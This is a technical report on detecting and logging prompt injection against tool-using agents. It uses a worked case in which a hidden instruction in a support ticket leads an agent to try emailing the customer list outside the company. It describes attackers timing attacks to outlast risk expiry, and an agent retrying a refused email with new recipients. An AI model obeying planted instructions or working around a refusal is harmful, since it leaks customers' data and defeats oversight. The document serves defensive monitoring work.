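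Microsoft's investigation playbook describes a `JailbreakDetected` value of true as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack, TechInformed reports. Microsoft (2026) tells investigators to establish who used the system, when, and what it accessed, and then to evaluate any detection as part of that chain of activity.

### How accurate are the detectors?

Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from tools. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model and saved the results. Liu then planted attacks in the data, reran the calls, and counted a result as injected if it had changed.

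Two of the test sets came from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench, the latter of which simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. A third, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers. For seven of the detectors, the table gives false positives at each detector's default threshold and detection rates at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless text in that test.

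| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
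| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The best detectors do well on both agent benchmarks, but a good result on one test doesn't reliably predict the result on another. In 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. But Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. That data also contained most of the attack strings that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those strings appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them no more often than new ones. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data.

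False-positive rates transferred better between the two agent benchmarks, but rates on ordinary prose did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 66.9% of τ-bench's tool results, so the company should measure false positives on its own tickets and customer records.

Nearly any detector has trouble classifying some harmless text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested detectors on retrieved documents. ProtectAI's classifier caught 88.8% of attacks and flagged 7.0% of benign text, while Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90.0% and flagged 69.0%, including much documentation and how-to text. Out of context, an ordinary instruction to a reader looks like an instruction to the agent. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 out of 1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) still flagged about a third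 of benign text on security topics. A customer who pastes a phishing email into a ticket to ask whether it is genuine could easily set off such a detector.

Detectors can also read the agent's tool calls instead of the incoming text. Abbasi and colleagues trained several such detectors on the AgentDrift benchmark, but none ranked runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo, better than chance. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that was not trained on either benchmark, had a ranking score of 0.930 on AgentDojo, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set.

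All these figures come from fixed sets of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector would lower its detection rate.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 items a day, of which 10 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, roughly in line with the best of Liu's results. It raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day.

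The share of alerts that are true is called precision. If π is the share of reads that are attacks, R the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

With π = 0.00001, R = 0.9 and F = 0.01, precision is 0.09%, or about one true alert in 1,100. For half the alerts to be true, the company would need a false-positive rate of about one in 111,000. Current tests are too small to show a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results, but even if those results were independent, this would be statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 0.9%.

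This problem is often hard to see in published evaluations because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' traces, and attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each test set that also included normal examples. One of their own detectors had a ranking score of 0.879, yet it would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector's precision would fall from 0.893 to 0.070 if the number of benign texts per attack rose from 9 to 999.

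The company can reduce the false alerts by joining two kinds of event. It raises an alert only if a sensitive tool call follows the flagged read in the same session. Suppose that this happens after 2% of harmless reads and after every detected attack:

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Detector and sensitive tool call | 9 | about 200 | 4.3% |

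If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, reviewing the alerts in the first row takes about 830 hours a day, and those in the second about 17. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against deceptive interactions, similarly suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of what the defence examines.

The 2% figure depends on the definition of "sensitive". A support agent answers most tickets by email, so if every `send_email` call counted, the join would remove few false alerts. The company would have to count only unusual calls, such as an email to an address that does not belong to the customer who opened the ticket. The calculation also assumes that flagged harmless reads lead to sensitive calls no more often than other harmless reads do. That may be optimistic, because a ticket asking the company to send an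 invoice to the customer's accountant both resembles an injection and leads to a sensitive call. If 20% of the flagged harmless reads preceded a sensitive call, about 2,000 false alerts would remain.

The join also hides attacks that the model ignored, so the company should keep those signals in the log without alerting on them.

### Adding up weak signals

An attacker can spread an attack over several messages, none suspicious enough to trigger an alert on its own. PRISM is designed to catch this by adding up risk. It adds risk from suspicious prompts and tool results to the session, and risk from suspicious incoming messages to the conversation, so that unrelated sessions on a shared channel do not affect one another.

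As a session's risk rises, PRISM first adds a notice warning the model not to obey instructions in fetched content, then blocks high-risk tools, and then stops the agent from creating sub-agents. Each risk entry expires after a time the operator can set, and a periodic sweep removes expired entries.

Suppose the company's harness adds up detector scores, warns the model at 0.5 and blocks `send_email` at 1.0. Ticket c-7 would trigger only the warning. If the agent then read a second ticket with a score of 0.45, the total would reach 1.07 and the harness would block the email. If c-7's entry had already expired, the total would be 0.45 and the harness wouldn't even warn the model. An attacker who knows the time-to-live can wait for the first entry to expire before sending the second ticket, and Li acknowledges that the defence depends on how the attacker paces the attack.

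A long session can also build up a higher risk score from false flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads 100 harmless items has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. PRISM also raises the session's score when a scan fails. In Li's tests, this caused PRISM to block some harmless training examples that quoted attacks. A total of 1.07 could come from two suspicious tickets or from a series of timeouts, so the log should record each contribution, its cause and its expiry time.

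Li reports preliminary results on 80 hand-written cases, 44 of them attacks:

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 40.9% | 22.2% |
| PRISM's checks inside the agent software | 45.5% | 19.4% |
| The same, plus the scanner | 54.5% | 13.9% |
| Full PRISM | 95.5% | 13.9% |

In the last step, PRISM's tool policy blocked 18 more attacks, all of them unauthorised or dangerous tool requests. The high final figure therefore mainly supports checking tool calls. None of these configurations removes only risk accumulation, so the results don't show how much it contributes. The scanner was also slow in this setup, taking at least 12.5 seconds in one in twenty cases.

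### Scores below the threshold

The company could save space by discarding every score below 0.80, but it would lose much of the detector's useful output. In Liu's results, PIGuard caught roughly three-quarters of AgentDojo's injections at its default threshold, but only 2.1% at a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of harmless results. Most of the injections scored between the two thresholds, so a log that kept only scores above the stricter one would omit them.

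Those lower scores can be useful when combined with a later tool call. Suppose that lowering the company's threshold to 0.60 would flag 3% of harmless reads, producing about 30,000 false alerts a day. If 2% of harmless reads are followed by a sensitive tool call, applying the lower threshold only to reads followed by such a call would reduce the false alerts to about 600 a day. This rule would flag c-7, because the model proposed the email after reading it.

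Stored scores also let the company test a new threshold on past traffic before adopting it. If three tickets from the same web form score 0.45, 0.62 and then 0.78 over a week, someone may be refining an attack. Scores can be compared only if the same version of the detector produced them.

How useful this is depends on the detector. One of Shire and Kim's detectors scored 62.8% of difficult harmless texts at 0.1 or less and 32.1% at 0.9 or more, leaving only about 5% in between. Moving that detector's threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 would add or remove few false alarms on such texts.

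## What should be recorded when a tool call is allowed, changed or refused?

In s-41, the detector raises no alert on ticket c-7, so the tool policy is the last check before the customer list leaves the company. At step 3, after the agent has read the ticket and fetched customer records with `search_crm`, the model proposes `send_email`. Version 12 of the company's policy contains the rule "no external recipient after untrusted read". The rule counts an address as external unless it belongs to the company or to the contact named on the ticket, whom the agent needs to be able to answer. The address in the hidden instruction belongs to neither, so the policy refuses the call.

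The harness then writes a decision record, which is the event stating what a tool policy or a person decided about one tool call, and under which rule. The field names here are illustrative, since standard names for decisions are still in draft:

```
event              tool decision
decision           d-3
session            s-41, step 3
tool call          t-3, send_email
arguments          keyed hash 7b1d…
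recipient          external, keyed hash e05a…
attachment         customer records, keyed hash 3c88…
input labels       untrusted, private
items in input     c-7, output of t-2
policy             support-tools, version 12
rule               no external recipient after untrusted read
outcome            refuse
decided by         rule
approval           none
enforcement mode   enforced
```

The record describes the arguments by fingerprint and by class. The fingerprint shows whether two calls had the same arguments, and the classes "external" and "customer records" show why this call mattered. The harness should copy the labels into the record at the time of the decision, since later reads can change them. It should also record the policy version, because the company may later rewrite the rule and an investigator will need the wording that applied when the decision was made.

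A check can only record what it has access to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack, in which a calendar assistant reads a meeting invitation that contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A wrapper around the email tool can check the recipient but has no access to the invitation. A check at the email service receives a valid credential and an external address, so it must either refuse all external mail or let this message through. Only a check in the software that runs the whole workflow can apply a rule like the company's, but a call that bypasses that software also bypasses the check. The paper therefore recommends several layers of checks. If each layer writes its own record under the same call identifier, an investigator can see which one stopped the email.

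Many harnesses have no such rule to log. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use but didn't check the argument values of each call by default. A log from such a framework could show that the agent was allowed to use `send_email`, but not that it was allowed to email a particular recipient, because the framework made no decision about that.

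### Proposal, decision, execution and effect

The refusal in d-3 doesn't prove that the customer list stayed inside the company. The model proposes a call, the policy decides, the harness runs the tool, and something changes in the outside world. These are four separate facts, and a fault can come between any two of them:

| Decision | Execution | Effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Not run | No email | The refusal worked |
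| Refuse | Ran | Email sent | The harness ignored the refusal |
| Allow | Not run | No email | The harness lost the approval or crashed |
| Allow | Ran once, reported a timeout | Email sent | The error hid a successful send |
| Allow | Ran twice | Two emails sent | A retry repeated the call |

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) looked for such mismatches by recording decisions, calls, dispatches and state changes separately. One set of tests used n8n, a product for building automated workflows. Each workflow had to carry out a protected action after a person chose Approve and prevent it after a person chose Reject. If a workflow carried out the action after Reject, a log of decisions alone would show a correct refusal and a log of executions alone would show an ordinary action, so someone would have to join the two logs to find the fault.

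The study also tested agent harnesses, varying conditions such as the delivery of confirmations and the restoration of earlier state. If a harness loses an approval when it restores a session, the approved call may never run, which is easy to mistake for a refusal. A harness may also execute one approved call several times after a retry or a resumed session. The log therefore needs a count of executions, which Shah and Kathrotia include in their record of each action.

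The harness can record that it ran `send_email` and what the tool returned, but only the mail service's log can show whether it sent the message. If the execution event stores the mail service's message identifier, the company can match the two logs. The harness should also write an execution event with the value "not run" for every refused call, because a missing event could otherwise mean a refusal, a crash or a lost record.

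A policy can also change a call, for example by turning the email into a draft or removing one of its recipients. The record then needs one fingerprint of the arguments the model proposed, another of the arguments the harness ran, and the names of the fields that changed. With only the second fingerprint, an investigator would conclude that the model had proposed a harmless draft.

### Rules on trial

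The enforcement mode shows whether the harness applied a rule's decision or only logged it. Companies often try out a rule before enforcing it. Suppose version 11 of the support policy counts every address outside the company as external, and the company first runs the rule in observe-only mode. The harness evaluates the rule and logs the result, but runs each call anyway. Within a day, the log shows that the rule would have refused nearly every reply to a customer, so the company adds an exception in version 12 for the contact on the ticket.

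Without a mode field, those records would look like thousands of real refusals. If c-7 had arrived during the trial, the log would have shown "refuse" for an email that went out. The mode has to be stored for each rule, because one call may match both an enforced rule and one still on trial. The record should therefore hold each rule's result as well as the final decision.

Codex's network-access event makes a similar distinction. According to a pull request by mcgrew-oai (2026), the event has separate fields for scope, decision, source and reason. If a second decision-maker overrides the baseline policy and allows a connection, the event records the decision as `allow` but can still give the reason as `not_allowed`. An investigator can then find every connection that the baseline would have stopped.

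### Binding an approval to the call

Some policies hold a doubtful call and ask a person. If the company's policy had done this with t-3, the approval would have to cover the exact email that the employee saw and nothing else. A harness can bind an approval in four steps:

1. It puts the arguments into a fixed order and format, and computes a fingerprint of them together with the tool's name.
2. It shows the arguments to the person and logs which fields it showed.
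3. If the person agrees, it stores the approval with the fingerprint, the person's identity, an expiry time and the number of runs allowed.
4. Just before running the tool, it computes the fingerprint again and goes ahead only if the two match.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, works roughly this way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that version 0.23.1 looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. Codex's documentation does not specify what a one-time approval covers.

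The harness should also log which fields it showed in the approval prompt, because matching the arguments isn't always enough. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collected 17 published security advisories about products whose lasting effects went beyond an approval, an allowlist entry or an operator's policy. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. An approval prompt for an email that shows the "to" field but hides the "bcc" field would have this flaw.

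In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change to something the call depended on, such as a script or a configuration entry. If a person approves running `report.sh` and someone then edits the script, the call's effect changes even though its arguments stay the same, so the fingerprint would have to cover the script's contents too. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, go further by requiring the system to reload all current facts and decide again before acting on an approved draft, though they have not tested that step.

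People also need enough information to judge what they are approving. Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the operation, its destination and arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the scope of the task. The person should be able to approve once, narrow the scope, edit the arguments or refuse. For t-3, the employee would see that customer records were about to go to an unknown address after the agent had read a stranger's ticket.

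They warn that people who get too many prompts approve them mechanically. The log can help detect this if it records the time between each prompt and its answer, because forty approvals at two seconds each are weak evidence that anyone read the prompts. Claude Code's optional traces already include a span for the time spent waiting on a permission decision.

### "Approved for the session"

Many products also let a person approve a whole class of calls until the session ends. Suppose that in another session, s-52, an employee lets the agent email a price list at 9:00 and chooses "allow for the rest of the session". At 9:40 the agent reads a poisoned ticket and emails out the customer list. Neither the employee nor an administrator considered that second email, but the employee will appear to have approved the leak if the harness logs the email as "approved by user", and an administrator will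 appear to be to blame if the harness logs it as allowed by configuration.

The grant should therefore have its own event:

```
event          approval
approval       a-1
session        s-52
granted by     employee e-9
shown          call t-1, keyed hash 22f0…
covers         send_email, any recipient
runs           unlimited
expires        end of session
```

The decision record for the 9:40 email would then list "earlier approval, a-1" as the decider. An investigator could follow the link and find that the employee had seen only the price list and that the grant was far too broad.

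### The model's stated reason

Agents often attach a short explanation to a tool call. In s-41 it might be "Sending the customer list to our accounting partner, as requested". The policy never used that explanation, so it can't be the reason for the policy's decision. If the harness copied it into the record's reason field, the field would contain the attacker's cover story instead of the rule that was applied.

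It isn't reliable evidence about the model either. Zhu and Wang cite research showing that a model's explanation can leave out factors that influenced its output. They have the model make specific claims instead, about such things as the tool, the destination and the number of records. A server then compares these with facts it holds independently, including a certificate of what the user's request permits. For a numeric limit, let x be the proposed call, e the model's explanation and C the certificate, and let b be the number of records in each. The claim passes only if

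b(x) ≤ b(e) ≤ b(C).

Suppose the employee's request permits the agent to send one customer record, and t-3 would send 2,000. If the model's stated count is one, the first inequality fails because 2,000 is greater than 1. If the stated count is 2,000, the second inequality fails because the request permits only one. The model's explanation cannot expand what the request permits. The server refuses a call if a claim contradicts the facts, and sends the call for review if a claim is uncertain or incomplete.

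The evidence for this method is still limited. All 136 test scenarios ended as specified, and none of the 96 containing a serious contradiction was allowed. But Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves, so these results mainly show that the software follows its design. They also tested 12 attack proposals adapted from AgentDojo. Existing controls had already kept all 12 from running automatically, and the claim check refused them outright.

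The log should keep the design's separation. It should record the rule or the failed comparison as the reason for a decision. If the company also keeps the model's explanation, that explanation should go in a separate field marked as the model's claim.

### What Claude Code and Codex record

The coding agents Claude Code and Codex can both export a decision event through OpenTelemetry if someone turns the export on. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the events for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes the telemetry for Codex.

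| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `tool_decision` | `codex.tool_decision` |
| Decision | `accept`, `reject` | `approved`, `approved_for_session`, `denied`, `abort` |
| Who or what decided | `config`, `hook`, `user_permanent`, `user_temporary`, `user_abort`, `user_reject` | `config`, `user`, `automated_reviewer` |
| Identifier shared with the result event | `tool_use_id` | `call_id` |
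| Wider identifiers | Session and user prompt | Conversation |
| Policy in force | Separate event with an optional digest | Sandbox and approval settings |
| Rule that matched | No field | No field |
| Content read before the call | No field | No field |

In March 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026) added the third Codex source, which separates approvals by an automated reviewer from those by a user or a setting. Without it, a company could not tell how many of its approvals involved a person.

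Claude Code's source values are more detailed, but `config` can mean a project setting, a personal rule, a company-wide policy, the current permission mode, an earlier grant for the session, or a tool that Claude Code treats as inherently safe. Anthropic states that the event doesn't show which of these applied. Claude Code also reports `config` when the approval prompt itself fails, so someone reading the log can mistake the failure for a rule being applied. Before version 2.1.216 it reported those failures as `user_reject`, so an upgrade could lower the number of human refusals on a chart even if users behaved as before.

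Claude Code's logged values for session grants are ambiguous in a way that would cause trouble in s-52. In its interactive terminal, `user_temporary` covers both a single "yes" and a grant to read or edit files for the rest of the session. Later calls under that grant appear as `config`. In non-interactive sessions, those later calls also appear as `user_temporary`, so one choice could look like forty separate approvals. Codex has a separate value, `approved_for_session`, for session-wide grants.

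The shared identifiers are more useful. In Claude Code, `tool_use_id` links a decision to its result, and `prompt.id` links all the events that followed one user prompt. The result event is logged only after a tool has run, so a refused call has a decision event but no result event. Investigators should sort a session's events by timestamp first, because the sequence counter is kept per process and its values can repeat when someone resumes the session.

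Claude Code can also export a digest of the company-wide settings at the start of a session and whenever they change. Two machines with the same digest run the same company-wide policy. An investigator can use the digest much like a policy version, but has to match it to each decision by session and time. The digest also leaves out developers' personal rules.

A permission decision in Claude Code can rewrite a tool call's arguments, so the decision and result events may contain different values. A company can compare the two only if it has turned on argument logging, which is off by default.

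Neither decision event has a field for what the agent had read before the call, who could have written it, or how far the operator trusted it. This gap, in the last row of the table, is the most serious one for prompt injection. Suppose the company ran its support agent on Claude Code and enforced its rule with a hook, a program that the harness runs at a set point, in this case just before each tool call. For t-3, the event would show that a hook had rejected a tool called `mcp_tool`, the default placeholder name for tools on servers the company had added itself.

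The company could fill this gap by having the hook write its own decision record with the rule, the policy version and the labels, provided the company tracks what the agent has read. Claude Code passes the hook the same `tool_use_id` that appears in the event, so the record can be matched to the event. OpenAI documents a similar hook in Codex that can run a policy script before a shell command.

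### Fuller records in the research literature

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, give a sample audit entry that covers more of what s-41 needs. It describes a call that reads a project file, and contains these groups of fields:

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Session | Session, user, model and software version |
| Plan | Current step, number of changes to the plan, hash of the user's intent |
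| Tool | Server, tool, call identifier, parameters and a hash of them |
| Permission | Whether the call was in scope, and how long the permission has left |
| Data flow | Trust labels of the input and output, and where the output went |
| Policy decision | Policy name and version, decision, hash of the context |
| Outcome | Status, duration, size and hash of the output, side effects |

Someone who has kept the original context can check it against the context hash to confirm that the policy decision was based on it, but nobody can recover the context from the hash. Chen and colleagues say the entry is illustrative and has not been validated in production.

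The entry shows how easily raw text gets into such records. Chen and colleagues recommend hashing parameters instead of logging them, but their sample prints the file's path beside its hash. The sample also names a policy with several conditions but doesn't identify any of them, so an entry for a refusal would not show which condition the call failed. Because the decision and the outcome are in one entry, the harness would have to wait for the tool to finish before writing it, or edit it afterwards. If the harness crashed while the tool was running, the decision could be lost.

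Their sample policy requires a person's approval for any write to a file larger than 10 megabytes, and refuses the write if nobody answers within 30 seconds. A record that showed only "refuse" would not distinguish a person's refusal from a timeout, so the decider field needs a separate value for timeouts.

Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, list seven kinds of information to log. For t-3 they would be:

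| Kind of information | Value for t-3 |
|---|---|
| Task behind the call | Deal with ticket c-7 |
| Authority | The employee's session, its permitted scope and expiry |
| Arguments, with sensitive fields redacted | External recipient, customer records |
| Output | None, because the tool did not run |
| Delegation at the time of the call | No sub-agent |
| Policy decision | Refused; matched rule, risk score and approval status |
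| Links to earlier content | c-7, output of t-2 |

Record d-3 can leave out the employee's identity because session s-41 supplies it. When sub-agents are involved, the record needs the whole chain back to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues also consider the links to earlier content the most resource-intensive item to record and query at scale, but give no measurements. Shah and Kathrotia's figures suggest that writing the links takes few resources, so searching them probably takes most of the resources.

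By the test in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), such records are complete if an investigator can follow any action from the user's request through the policy, the tool call and the decision to the outcome. Identifiers and hashes can link these steps, so the log doesn't necessarily need the user's own words.

### The calls after a refusal

When the policy refuses t-3, the harness returns an error to the model, and the model continues. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that a trace of successful calls alone cannot represent the effect of a denied action. The model's next call may depend on the refusal, and agents do sometimes work around one. Suppose s-41 goes on like this:

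| Call | Proposed email | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| t-3 | Customer list to the address in the hidden instruction | Refuse |
| t-4 | Same list to a second outside address | Refuse |
| t-5 | Same list to the contact named on ticket c-7 | Allow |

Version 12 of the policy allows the last email because it treats the ticket's contact as a legitimate recipient. But a stranger filled in that web form, so the contact's address may belong to the attacker. The record for t-5 looks like a support agent answering a ticket until it is compared with the record for t-3, which shows that the policy had blocked the attachment with the fingerprint `3c88…` two calls earlier. The company could write an alert for any allowed call that reuses an argument from a recently refused one. The records would also show that the rule needs to check the attachment as well as the recipient.

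A refusal message becomes part of the model's input and can help an attacker. For example, "refused: recipient is not the ticket's contact" reveals which address to try next. Zhu and Wang note that an attacker could exploit detailed feedback, and suggest giving the model only coarse error messages. The harness can return "not permitted" to the model and log the exact rule. It should also log the message the model received, so that an investigator can judge how much the model could have learned from it.

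A company that keeps only a sample of routine calls to save space should keep every call for the rest of a session once the policy has refused one. In s-41, keeping only one allowed call in ten would most likely have left out t-5.

Logging refusals also helps the company find the policy's mistakes. If a customer asks the company to send an invoice to an accountant, version 12 will refuse because the accountant is not the contact on the ticket. Surapani and colleagues observe that studies almost always leave out the rate of false refusals, although a policy that refused every call would score perfectly against attacks. To measure that rate, the company needs to log each refusal and add a later event whenever a reviewer finds that the call should have been allowed.

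## Do shared telemetry formats have fields for these events?

The company made up the field names in the records of s-41. That causes no trouble until it buys an agent and a detector from vendors that use different names for the same facts. Someone then has to write code to translate the names before an investigator can search the logs together. A shared format should make that code unnecessary.

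OpenTelemetry has a shared format for traces, and the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) has one for security events. Both can record that the agent called `read_ticket`, but neither has a standard AI field for how far the company trusted the ticket or for linking the ticket to the decision about the email.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists nine standard operations, including model calls (`chat`), agent runs (`invoke_agent`), tool executions (`execute_tool`) and searches of a document store (`retrieval`). In these terms, s-41 could look like this, with explanatory notes on the right:

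```
invoke_agent support-agent     session s-41
  chat                         model asks for read_ticket
  execute_tool read_ticket     call t-1
  chat                         model asks for search_crm
  execute_tool search_crm      call t-2
  chat                         model asks for send_email
```

The trace has no `execute_tool` span for t-3 because the policy blocked the call and the tool never ran. The last `chat` span covers the model's request, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines it as a call that generates a response or requests a tool. But the request is part of the model's output, which is recorded only if the operator turns on content capture. With default settings, the trace might not show that the model tried to send an email.

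Some standard fields would fit the content-read event. A tool call identifier links the ticket to `read_ticket`, and a data source identifier could name the ticket system. For a `retrieval` operation, the trace can list each document with an identifier and a relevance score. If the agent had found c-7 by searching, that list could include c-7's identifier. The relevance score can't replace a trust label, because it measures how well a document matches the query, and an attacker can write a ticket to match common queries.

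The company could also put the detector's score in OpenTelemetry's evaluation fields, which are meant for rating a model's responses on metrics such as relevance. The scan of c-7 would be recorded with the name "prompt injection", the value 0.62 and the label "below threshold". None of these fields holds the threshold or the detector's version. OpenTelemetry also warns that the same score can mean opposite things in different evaluation systems.

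### A standard without a release

The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), releases 1.37 to 1.41 added MCP calls, retrieval and workflows, and all of the conventions still had the status "Development" in May 2026. Greptime describes the library for OpenAI's models as the most mature, with community libraries covering Anthropic and others.

The project then moved the conventions to their own repository so that it could develop and version them independently. It no longer maintains the old page (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). OpenTelemetry's list showed 123 open issues in the new repository in late May. In June, OpenTelemetry's introduction to the repository still had "TODO" in place of a schema address, which receiving software uses to identify the version of the names in a record. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of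 21 August the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release.

Old and new field names will coexist for some time. For example, `gen_ai.provider.name` has replaced `gen_ai.system`, but OpenTelemetry tells the makers of libraries that use version 1.36.0 or earlier of its conventions to keep the old names by default and switch only when an operator sets an environment variable. Two libraries in the same agent can therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for the new name would miss records that use the old one. The company should store the version of its logging library with each session.

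### The draft guardrail span

OpenTelemetry's published conventions have no operation for a security check. Draft pull request 3233, which contributors opened in December 2025, would add one called `apply_guardrail`. A guardrail can check either content or an action, so the operation would cover both the company's detector and its tool policy. Its span would record the type of target, one of five decisions (including allow and deny), the policy's identifiers and a hash of the input. Each problem found would get a separate event inside the span.

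Reviewers disagreed about the words "guardian" and "guardrail", three-way verdicts, and policy mode. The wording matters least to an investigator, because a log with only two verdicts would misreport calls that the policy refers to a person, and a log without the policy mode wouldn't distinguish trial rules from enforced ones.

Microsoft has already shipped a version of the draft in its Python and JavaScript libraries. Both words survive there: Microsoft names the Python class `ApplyGuardrailScope` and calls the spans it creates "guardian spans". The fields appear in Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* and, for individual problems, in Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*. The company could fill them in for s-41 like this (the values are illustrative):

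| Microsoft's field | Detector scans c-7 | Policy decides on t-3 |
|---|---|---|
| `guardianName`, `guardianVersion` | ticket-scan, 2.4 | tool policy |
| `targetType`, `targetId` | model input, c-7 | tool call, t-3 |
| `contentInputHash` | `9f2c…` | `7b1d…` |
| `policyName`, `policyVersion` | none | support-tools, 12 |
| `decisionType` | allow | deny |
| `decisionCode` | below threshold | external recipient after untrusted read |
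| `riskCategory` | prompt injection | data leak |
| `riskScore` | 0.62 | none |
| `riskSeverity` | high | high |

This covers most of the injection signal and much of the decision record. There is no field for the detector's threshold, but it could go in `riskMetadata`, a list of short strings about the finding. Microsoft gives "field:bcc" and "count:3" as examples and forbids personal data there. A string like "threshold:0.80" would fit.

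No shared field links the two columns. The hash in the second column is a fingerprint of the proposed email, so an investigator can't use it to find c-7. The shared trace shows that the scan came first, but not that the ticket was still in the model's input when the policy decided. A company could record this with a span link, which is a reference from one span to another that isn't its parent. Microsoft accepts span links when a program creates a guardrail span, but leaves the developer to decide what to link.

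Microsoft also recommends placing each guardrail span inside the span of the operation it protects. For t-3, the harness would have to open an `execute_tool` span before the policy made its decision. The refused call would then appear in the trace, but an `execute_tool` span would no longer prove that a tool ran, so the company would still need its separate execution event.

Microsoft's code example has a more serious weakness, which is that a crashed check could be logged as a decision to allow the content. The program opens the span with the decision set to allow, runs the check, records a finding of hate speech with a score of 0.95, and only then changes the decision to deny. If the check crashed before that last step, the span could keep its original value. A developer can avoid this by setting an explicit failure code at the start and replacing it when the check finishes.

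### The threat detection proposal

In May 2026 a GitHub user submitted a smaller scheme to OpenTelemetry, eeee2345's *OTEP* (the letters stand for OpenTelemetry Enhancement Proposal). The text, *Agent threat detection semantic conventions*, defines five attributes that any detector or policy engine could add to a span:

| Attribute | Contents | Value for the refusal of t-3 |
|---|---|---|
| `rule_id` | Rule that matched | `no-external-after-untrusted` |
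| `ruleset` | Name and version of the rules | `support-tools@12` |
| `severity` | Low, medium, high or critical | high |
| `action` | Allow, block, warn or ask | block |
| `correlation_id` | Optional link to another record | d-3 |

All five names begin with `agent.threat.detection`. The proposal does not use the usual `gen_ai` prefix because some checks, such as a firewall for MCP traffic, can stop a tool call before any language model is involved.

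The proposal requires `action` whenever a check evaluates an operation, even if nothing matches, so a reader could tell a scan that found nothing from one that never ran. But it has no field for a score, so the scan of c-7 would appear only as `allow`, without its score of 0.62. The value `ask` means that the policy consults a person, but no value records the person's answer. The proposal also omits values for redacted and rewritten calls, to keep the list short.

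The proposal closed on 16 May, the day it opened, because OpenTelemetry doesn't generally use enhancement proposals for naming conventions, as project member trask explained. OpenTelemetry didn't reject the idea itself, and eeee2345 moved the discussion to issue 132 in the new generative AI repository. Another participant, luckyPipewrench, had asked for named products to be removed so that the convention would not appear to favour one set of rules.

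The attributes were still unsettled. An automated review pointed out that the text discouraged using `correlation_id` for joins inside a tracing system, but elsewhere called it the natural key for joining a detection to a later repair. In the closing comment, eeee2345 listed `matched_pattern` as the fifth attribute instead and went back to the `gen_ai` prefix. Software written for the May text may need changes as a result.

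### Logging a trial as "allow"

The proposal recommends that a rule still being tested log `action = allow`, with the rule's identifier and severity showing what it found. Logging `block` would mislead operators if the call ran, but `allow` also misleads them, in a different way.

Suppose the company had used these attributes while testing version 11 of its policy, which would have refused nearly every reply to a customer. The policy wasn't enforced during the test, so every call ran and every record would contain `allow`. An employee who counted blocks to predict how disruptive the new rule would be would find none. The company might then enforce the rule and block nearly all of its support desk's replies.

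Three quite different situations could produce the same action:

| What happened | Rule's own result | Logged action |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on trial would have refused the call | Refuse | `allow` |
| An enforced rule matched and permitted the call | Allow | `allow` |
| An enforced rule refused, but an exception overrode it | Refuse | `allow` |

The other attributes don't fully separate these cases. Severity indicates how serious the finding is, but an operator may choose only to warn about a serious one. The rule's identifier helps only if the reader also has a history of which rules were on trial and when.

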